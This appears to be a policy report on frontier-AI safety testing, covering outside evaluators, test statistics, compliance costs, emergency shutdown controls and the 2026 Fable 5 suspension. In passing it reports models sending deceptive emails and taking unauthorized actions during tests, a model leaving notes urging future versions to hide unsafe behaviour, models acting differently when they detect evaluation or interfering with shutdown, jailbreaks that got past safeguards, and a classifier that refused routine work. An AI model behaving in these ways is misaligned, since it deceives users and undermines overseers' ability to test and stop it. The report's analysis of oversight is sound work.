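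Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics said the new arrangements offered much less. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Before the Hugging Face incident, one OpenAI team noticed warning signs that its leaders did not act on, and an assessor confined to agreed questions could miss similar signs.

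METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside reviewer can add a lot to a company's own risk assessment. In a project that predated the new embedded programme and was separate from it, METR interviewed employees and studied about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

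Readers cannot fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a company analysis of the speed-up and new safety measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

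Verifiers also need independence, and for now the companies choose who reviews them. METR relies on donations and refuses payment for evaluations, but accepts free use of the companies' models. Anthropic has a closer financial arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal protections for outside evaluators, known as safe harbours, which could help researchers whom no company has invited.

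### What tests can miss

Testers may miss some of a model's abilities. In 2025 METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, and it expected that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would have raised its scores. It concluded that testing before release was not enough alone to manage risk, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Tests also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Once a model solves a test on every run, the test can no longer show how much more the model could do.

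A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint research with OpenAI showed that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects models' behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will keep giving the same reassuring result. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol begin leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

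Testers can respond by reading a model's written reasoning and studying what it does in ordinary work. Apollo plans to look for subversion both in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its own models. METR tried a broader approach in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the companies' use of AI agents at one point in time, so its timing doesn't depend on product releases.

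Other dangers arise only once people use a model. A customer may connect it to email, payment systems or other agents in a combination that no tester tried. The World Internet Conference points to risks that build up across tools and organizations and do not appear in any single answer. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments collect reports of harm after release, because even a perfectly designed safety policy would not prevent every serious accident.

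Tests can cause harm themselves, as they did at Hugging Face. The models that sent deceptive emails and took other unauthorized actions in the British tests came from Anthropic and OpenAI (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By October 1 it could resume most of its work (AISI, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*). It had originally allowed internet access because real attackers have it. Zero Energy ran with the internet off, which protected outsiders but made the exercise less realistic.

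### What a clean result proves

Even a careful test with no failures leaves room for a surprising number of failures in use. Suppose red-teamers make 1,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and its safeguards hold every time. Call the chance that the safeguards fail on any one attempt *p*. The chance of 1,000 attempts without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^1,000. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, set that chance at 5%:

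(1 − *p*)^1,000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

If about 1,000 trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce a clean run that long less than 5% of the time. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. Testers can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials.

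| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3 million | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

The true rate could be far lower than the limit, or even zero. But the calculation makes the optimistic assumption that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question give much less information than a thousand different attacks. Real attackers also look for the weakest point and share methods that work, so the failure rate could be much higher when they use the system.

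Showing that a danger exists takes far fewer trials, because a single success proves that an attack is possible. By the same arithmetic, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs imply, at 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under those test conditions.

### Testing, publishing and passing

A law could require a developer to test a model, to publish the results, or to achieve a particular result before release. These duties would have very different effects.

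A duty to test requires the developer to look for dangers and record what it finds, though outsiders might still not learn the results. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the documentation did not mention any safety tests for dangerous abilities. The company might have run them privately, but outsiders had no way to know, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out. Under a duty to test, a regulator could at least demand the records from any developer in its jurisdiction.

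A duty to publish test results would let customers and researchers compare how seriously companies test. That could help a careful company win business, but full results might also show criminals which attacks work. A law could require companies to publish their methods, the number of trials, the main findings and a note of anything withheld, and to give the sensitive details only to a verifier. Readers would then have to trust the verifier about evidence they cannot see, as they do with METR's reports on Anthropic, which come close to this model.

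Requiring developers to pass safety tests would stop some releases. Wilson proposes that Congress let developers release a powerful model only if it passes certain tests or they reduce the risks appropriately. The pass mark would be hard to set. If passing required safeguards that nobody could bypass, every system AISI had tested by the time of its trends report would have failed. A workable rule would have to allow some failures and state how many.

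A testing law would also need to count every time a developer runs the test. Suppose the law requires 1,000 trials without a failure, and a model's safeguards fail on average once in every 1,000 trials. The model has a 37% chance of passing. If the developer can run the test three times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 75%, even though the model is no safer.

Requiring a model to pass also gives its developer a reason to test it less thoroughly, since any danger it finds could block the launch. This makes outside testers more important. If the law requires only a test, a developer can investigate a worrying result without automatically losing its release date, but it can also release the model without fixing the problem.

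## How much money and time would mandatory testing cost?

A developer required to test every frontier model would pay for the tests and for staff to document them. It might also lose sales while it held back a finished model. The tests cost little compared with training the model, but a month's delay can cost hundreds of times more than the tests.

### Running the tests

In 2024 Wilson estimated that a high-quality set of pre-release tests would cost around $235,000. That was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million training cost of Google's Gemini, and 0.3% of the $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Wilson described the calculation as rough, but argued that testing would remain affordable even if the estimate was far off.

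Testing agents costs more because an agent calls the model at every step of a task, and a task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on making such tests cheaper, reports that running one agent through one set of software tasks costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200. Frontier models are often the most expensive to test. In *EarthVerse* (2026), which tests agents on Earth science and natural hazards, a run cost $3,272 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $2,502 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but $44 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

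Agents are also inconsistent, so testers need to repeat each run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 to put nine models through nine tests once. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Researchers can shrink an ordinary question-and-answer test to a hundredth of its size and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they have cut the work in agent tests by a factor of only two to three and a half.

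Costs rise further as agents take on longer tasks. AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. OpenAI charges $5 per million tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol reads and $30 per million that it writes, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). At those prices, one attempt that used a billion tokens would cost $5,000 to $30,000, and a hundred attempts would cost $500,000 to $3 million. A developer testing its own model would pay less than the list price.

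Cutting a model's attempts short saves money but misses some of its abilities. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person around 40 minutes. AISI found that with 50 million tokens, the model could complete tasks that take a person around four hours.

Some developers already spend far more on testing than Wilson's estimate. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks (OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026)). At the rates assumed in the Hugging Face article, $1.50 an hour for a weaker chip and $2.50 for a stronger one, the search would have cost between $1.05 million and $1.75 million, roughly four to seven times Wilson's estimate for a whole set of tests.

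Realistic tests can also need expensive materials. The head of EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked for a test in which models attack serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Training has become more expensive too. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Applying that increase to Wilson's figure for GPT-4 suggests a cost of about $780 million. A $5 million testing programme, about 20 times Wilson's estimate for testing, would add 0.6% to that. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier guessed that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. Wilson's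 figure is out of date, but the largest developers can still easily afford testing.

Independent testers such as METR, which relies on donations, have much less money. If a law required many more outside tests, it would have to specify who pays for them.

### Staff and paperwork

Skilled staff can cost more than computing. The think tank IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, so a team of 12 would cost about $4.2 million a year. A private developer would probably pay more. But the leading developers already employ such teams, so a mandate would cost them only the work it added.

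The best-documented estimate of paperwork is for a rule proposed by the Commerce Department under President Biden, which would have required developers of advanced models to report to it every quarter. Officials expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). Three business groups replied that the estimate was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

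Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the first year's work, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. At the $101 an hour that a Californian study assumed for lawyers, 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000. None of these numbers is reliable. Rinehart cites a federal audit that found agencies had underestimated one paperwork requirement by as much as $270 million and overestimated another by more than 12 million hours. But even the highest estimate for the Commerce rule is under $1 million, which is tiny for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training.

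Estimates for broader laws are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 study that found compliance with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost. The Act imposes many duties besides testing, so the figure does not apply to a minimal rule, but it does show how much the cost could grow if lawmakers kept adding duties.

Existing rules require some paperwork that a testing law wouldn't need. California, for example, requires large developers to review their published safety frameworks every year and update them within 30 days of any material change, according to National Law Review. A minimal rule would require a record of the tests and their results, which a competent tester keeps anyway.

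### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to add 10%, or $5 billion a year. If the finished model waits 30 days, the company forgoes:

$5 billion × 30/365 ≈ $411 million in sales.

Each day of waiting costs about $13.7 million, so a single day costs more than twice as much as the $5 million testing programme.

This calculation probably overstates the loss. It counts sales rather than profits, and a new model rarely brings in all its extra revenue on the first day. If the next model also comes out a month late, this one sells for a month longer, and the company recovers much of the money later. Customers also have less reason to leave if every developer faces the same wait. But a developer could permanently lose customers to a rival the law doesn't cover, and users go without a better product in the meantime.

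A fixed wait can delay each model without reducing the number a company releases. A company that releases a model every four months can keep that pace under a one-month wait if its researchers keep working during each review. Development would slow more if researchers needed feedback from real users before starting the next model.

The added delay also depends on what else the developer has to do before release. OpenAI, for example, collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5 (OpenAI). If the remaining release work takes four weeks, a three-week test done at the same time adds no delay, and a five-week test adds one week.

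Lawmakers and officials have considered review periods of 30 days (Trump's executive order), 45 days (Warner's bill) and 90 days (an earlier draft of the order). The table applies each period to the example company, on the assumption that the company waits the full period and can do its other release work during the review.

| Review period | Sales forgone with no other work left | With 14 days of other work left | With 28 days of other work left |
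|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $411 million | $219 million | $27 million |
| 45 days | $616 million | $425 million | $233 million |
| 90 days | $1.23 billion | $1.04 billion | $849 million |

Developers rarely reveal how long they take to release a finished model, but some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, is appropriate for most evaluations. A 30-day review would therefore add little delay for a developer that already followed the EU code, and about two weeks for one that spent only two weeks on testing. A 90-day review would delay both by at least two months.

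GPT-5.6 is the best recent example of a government delay. On June 26, 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI released the model only to customers the government had cleared. It released the model generally on July 9, after White House approval (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* puts the delay at about two weeks. But Roytburg and Nolan reported on June 26 that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before launch, and OpenAI later wrote that it had used the preview to strengthen its safeguards with outside experts and partners, so some of the wait was useful testing time. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have done that testing without the government's request. The company also objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools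 from the people who need them.

The executive order makes this kind of overlap harder, because the trusted-partner phase starts only after the government's review and usually precedes the public release. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the total delay can therefore exceed 30 days. The developer would wait less if officials and partners examined the model at the same time, but the partners would then be using a model whose dangers the government had not yet assessed.

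Delay can also make people less safe. Hayes and colleagues note that if a new model fixes a security flaw in the old one, a 30-day hold leaves customers with the flaw for another month.

### Why queues form

The table assumes that a review starts on time. If it doesn't, a 30-day review can take much longer.

The most obvious cause of delay is a shortage of testers. CAISI, which the government recently renamed CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). A temporary loan raised its 2026 funding to about $15 million. Suppose the centre can review two models a month, or 24 a year, but developers submit 30 a year. After a year, six models will be waiting, so the next developer will wait three months for its review to begin. For the example company, that wait alone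 would mean about $1.2 billion in forgone sales.

Hiring more testers would cost far less. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration has assigned to it. That includes $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running evaluations, the same amount the example company forgoes in one day of waiting. One House bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and a draft of another would authorize $100 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. More money would not fix the shortage immediately, because IFP believes CAISI must pay senior researchers more than the usual civil-service maximum to compete with industry.

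Developers can cause delays too. Outside testers often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage cap (Axios). A developer could shorten the review by raising the cap.

Reviews can also drag on when nobody has defined what counts as passing. According to TechTarget, the executive order does not specify what happens if a review finds a security concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6 before its release (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). Without a common standard, each additional agency can raise a new objection, and the developer cannot tell when it has done enough.

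The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The federation wants government-funded research centres to act as outside assessors. It accepts that this would take more time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. An extra assessor might catch mistakes, but it would lengthen the wait unless it worked at the same time as the agencies.

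Retesting updated models could cause the longest queues. A developer that updated its model every two weeks, with a 30-day review each time, would always have at least two versions under review. But if the law required testing only for the original release, an update that made the model much more dangerous could go untested.

The EU code separates minor updates from major ones. A developer can skip outside testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the full process. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause serious harm, the model must not score materially higher on quick tests of the relevant abilities, and the developer must know of no other change that would materially raise the risk. California requires a fresh public report when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to the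 law firm ZwillGen. Either approach lets a developer release a small repair quickly. But the developer is the first to judge whether a change is small, and it has an incentive to decide that it is.

### Whether tests pay for themselves

Wilson argues that testing could bring in business by making customers trust AI, but the evidence is weak. Wilson cites surveys in which only 39% of Americans said they would trust AI at work and 96% said principles of trustworthy AI mattered for trust. These answers don't show that people would buy more from a company that tested its models. Wilson also compares AI with aviation and food, where customers expect safety testing, but a chatbot's failures are usually less obvious than a plane crash. TechTarget suggests that government review of a model could either reassure customers or frustrate them.

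A more plausible argument is that tests can also save money by catching a fault before it causes an accident or forces a company to withdraw a product. The saving depends on how the developer distributes the model. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent within a day because it ran on computers OpenAI controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so finding a fault before release is worth much more.

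Suppose an accident would cost a company $500 million, and a $5 million test adds no delay. The test pays for itself if it reduces the chance of the accident by at least one percentage point. If the test also delays release by 30 days and permanently loses the company $411 million in sales, it must reduce the chance by about 83 points, which few tests could do. The calculation leaves out harm to everyone except the company, and that harm could justify a test that loses the company money.

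## What can an emergency stop switch off, and what happened when two models went offline in June 2026?

A developer that can repair a model on its own computers can also switch it off there. How much this achieves depends on where the developer interrupts the service, who else has a copy, and what the model has already done.

### Where the switches are

A frontier model is usually too large for a single chip, so the developer spreads each copy's weights across several chips. A popular service runs many copies in several data centres, some owned by the developer and others by cloud companies. When a request arrives, a routing program checks the account and sends the request to a copy with spare capacity. The user receives the answer over the internet but never sees the weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

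An agent also needs a program that gives the model a task, carries out the action the model chooses, sends back the result and prompts it for the next action. This program often runs on the customer's own machines.

A developer can interrupt the process in several places.

| Point of control | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Suspends a person or organization | The same person may return under another account |
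| Connections from other software | Cancels the digital keys that let programs and agents call the model | The customer may have another route to the model |
| Request filters | Blocks certain topics or sends them to a weaker model | Filters miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones |
| Inference servers | Unloads the model, so that it answers nobody | Copies on other companies' servers run until those companies act |
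| Computing power | Turns the machines off or disconnects them | Everything else on those machines stops too |
| Earlier version | Sends all requests to an older model | Users lose the newer abilities |

Large customers often reach a model through a cloud company, so the developer may need that company's help to stop it. Amazon's cloud business offered two routes to Anthropic's Fable 5 model (AWS, 2026), and Google and Microsoft also sold access. Customers also build models into their own tools and can lose track of where. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises businesses to check model names, aliases and automatic routing for connections that still lead to a suspended model.

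A filter is the least disruptive of these controls, and it can run all the time. When Fable 5 launched, requests on some risky topics went instead to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Such a partial stop doesn't affect most users, but it works only if the developer can describe dangerous requests well enough for software to recognize them.

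Cutting the power is much cruder, but it works even when the software ignores commands. Some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, which is a good reason to put the controls in systems that a model cannot change.

The developer also has to choose how abruptly to stop the model. If an agent is halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, an instant cut-off could leave the records split between the old database and the new one. A gentler method is to refuse new tasks and let running ones reach a safe point. That makes sense when the problem is that the model is inaccurate, but not when the agent is breaking into someone's network.

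### What a stop cannot reach

None of these controls works on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The commentator adakonig makes this point in *The Wrong Lever*: "An off-switch grips only what obeys." The developer's switch wouldn't work on stolen weights either, although the police might find and seize the thief's computers, or a cloud company might close the thief's account.

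A rival may also have copied some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, a company asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. An emergency stop ends the questioning, but the company can still use the model it has already trained.

A stop also cannot undo what an agent has already done. It cannot recall an email, return a payment or retrieve stolen data. An ordinary program that the agent has installed on another machine can keep running without the model. Even if OpenAI had stopped its agents sooner in July, Hugging Face would still have had to search its servers for whatever the agents had left behind.

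A stop should therefore preserve records of which accounts used the model, what it did and which outside systems it touched, because investigators need them. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy caused real problems with customers. Some of them presumably wanted their data deleted sooner.

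### The harm done by stopping

Switching off a model can hurt people who were using it safely. An electricity company could wait a day for a model that drafts its reports, but perhaps not for one that helps operators respond to a fault. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the June suspension hurt those defending computer networks, even though the government meant it to prevent cyberattacks.

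Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 1,000 referral letters a day, and its staff could sort only 400 by hand. If the model goes offline for 19 days, the backlog grows by 600 letters a day and reaches 11,400. With a backup model that can sort another 500 letters a day, it reaches only 1,900. These numbers are invented, but they show why a mediocre backup can be worth having.

The backup should come from a different developer if possible, because an order might cover all of one company's models. A customer such as a hospital also needs to test the backup in advance, because it can't sensibly do all the necessary checks on the evening its main model goes offline. Greenberg Traurig points out that a replacement may have to meet the customer's promises about data, its accuracy checks and the rules of its industry.

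Gartner, a business research firm, advised companies affected in June to list every process that used the suspended models. They were to rank each process by its importance, how much the model did on its own, how easily someone could reverse the model's actions and how heavily the process depended on that model. Gartner advised dealing first with the most important and most autonomous processes, and pausing any that could not tolerate a weaker substitute or one that behaved differently.

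Drills would help both developers and customers. A developer could pick a quiet hour, shut down one region, and measure the time between the decision and the model's last answer. The drill would need to include the developer's cloud partners, since they might be the slowest part of the shutdown. A customer could switch to its backup for an hour and see what broke. People who learn from drills that a stop will do little damage are also more likely to use it promptly when they suspect something is wrong.

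### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AISI, private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company had also told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

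On the evening of June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon's complaint was surprising because the company had invested heavily in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. The government may have asked for Amazon's opinion, according to an unnamed source cited in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

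Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic did not take them down then, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

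The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", but it did not order the company to switch anything off. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, quotes the wording. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers foreign companies. The requirement therefore applied to transfers to a student in Boston on a visa and to some of Anthropic's own researchers.

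Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. At 9:26 p.m. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5. Open sessions ended in an error, and new ones started with the account's default model or Opus 4.8, according to *Fable 5 Went Dark, and the Runbook Was Missing*, a blog post that cites the news site BleepingComputer. Anthropic's other models kept running.

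### Why the government acted, and why Anthropic objected

The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, so the government's case comes mostly from officials' later statements. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the export control was a reluctant last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the control by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

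Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that job belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that no other agencies had formally reviewed the letter, because the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026).

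Anthropic objected mainly that the jailbreak was trivial. In its June 12 statement, it said that the technique had revealed a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

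Anthropic published more evidence on June 30. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same work, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. All eight models listed for the demonstration in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

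Those tests seriously weaken the case that this was an emergency. If a Chinese model could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep attackers from doing it. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line".

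The government may have been worried about more than the flaws in that report. An official told Axios that Mythos was more capable than any other model on the market, so a bypass that reached more of its abilities would matter more than the same bypass in another model. The disagreement is then about whether a small flaw in the safeguards was a sign of larger ones. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of trying. That is good evidence that one would be hard to find, but Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually.

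Politics makes the government's motives harder to judge. Rozenshtein reports that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes. Some critics blamed Anthropic's marketing. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

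### The terms of the return

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide it without a licence to a list of trusted organizations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The new letter also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic could now check whether a user's employer was on the list and no longer had to check each user's nationality.

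The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, nearly 19 days after it went offline, and to the cloud companies' customers soon afterwards.

It returned with a new classifier, a small AI system that checks for dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, whose weakness had supposedly justified the suspension.

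The new classifier raised more false alarms. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, so that a jailbreak would have to get past a wide margin before reaching anything dangerous. The change widened that margin and caught more routine coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

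Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them.
- It would investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, report them and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
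- It would work with other companies on a voluntary security standard.

It is unclear which of these the government demanded. Fortune (2026) reported during the talks that nobody outside them knew what Anthropic had needed to do to get Mythos 5 cleared. According to GovConWire, Lutnick later said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That sounds much more like licensing than an emergency stop.

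Perhaps the most useful result was a proposed scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools do not, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use, or is easy to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, the two sides could at least have argued about something specific on June 12.

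### What the suspension cost

There is no good public figure for the losses. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that similar government actions could happen again and seriously harm its reputation. The article gives no estimate of sales lost in June.

A rough calculation gives some idea of the size. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in July, and Fable 5 accounted for 8% of spending on Anthropic's models among businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. If Fable had sold at that rate throughout the suspension, the missing sales would have been:

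$65 billion × 8% × 19/365 ≈ $271 million.

This is probably too high, because many customers would have used Opus 4.8 in the meantime, which Anthropic also charges for. Ramp's customers may also be unlike Anthropic's other customers. The company still grew quickly from annualized revenue of $47 billion in May. It might have grown faster without the suspension, but the Financial Times' sources mostly blamed Fable's slow sales on its high price, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*.

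There is even less evidence of harm to users. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but that does not establish that any patient suffered. According to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*, the American start-up Legion claimed in a lawsuit against the US government that every day without the model disrupted its product and operations. Nobody has published a measurement of Legion's losses. The company employs developers in Canada, so it would have lost some access even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality.

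Forrester's *Total Recall* judged that the order was unlikely to affect large companies substantially, because the models had been out for only three days and most businesses had not yet built them into their products. The same order a year later could have been far more disruptive.

### A working switch and a badly aimed order

A developer can withdraw a frontier model worldwide within hours. In June 2026, Anthropic removed two models from its own services and a major cloud company's less than five hours after it received the letter, while keeping its other models online. It might have been faster if Amodei and other executives had not spent part of the day arguing with officials. A law that required a shutdown within an hour would demand a faster response than Anthropic's, but we can't tell from the delay how long the technical work took.

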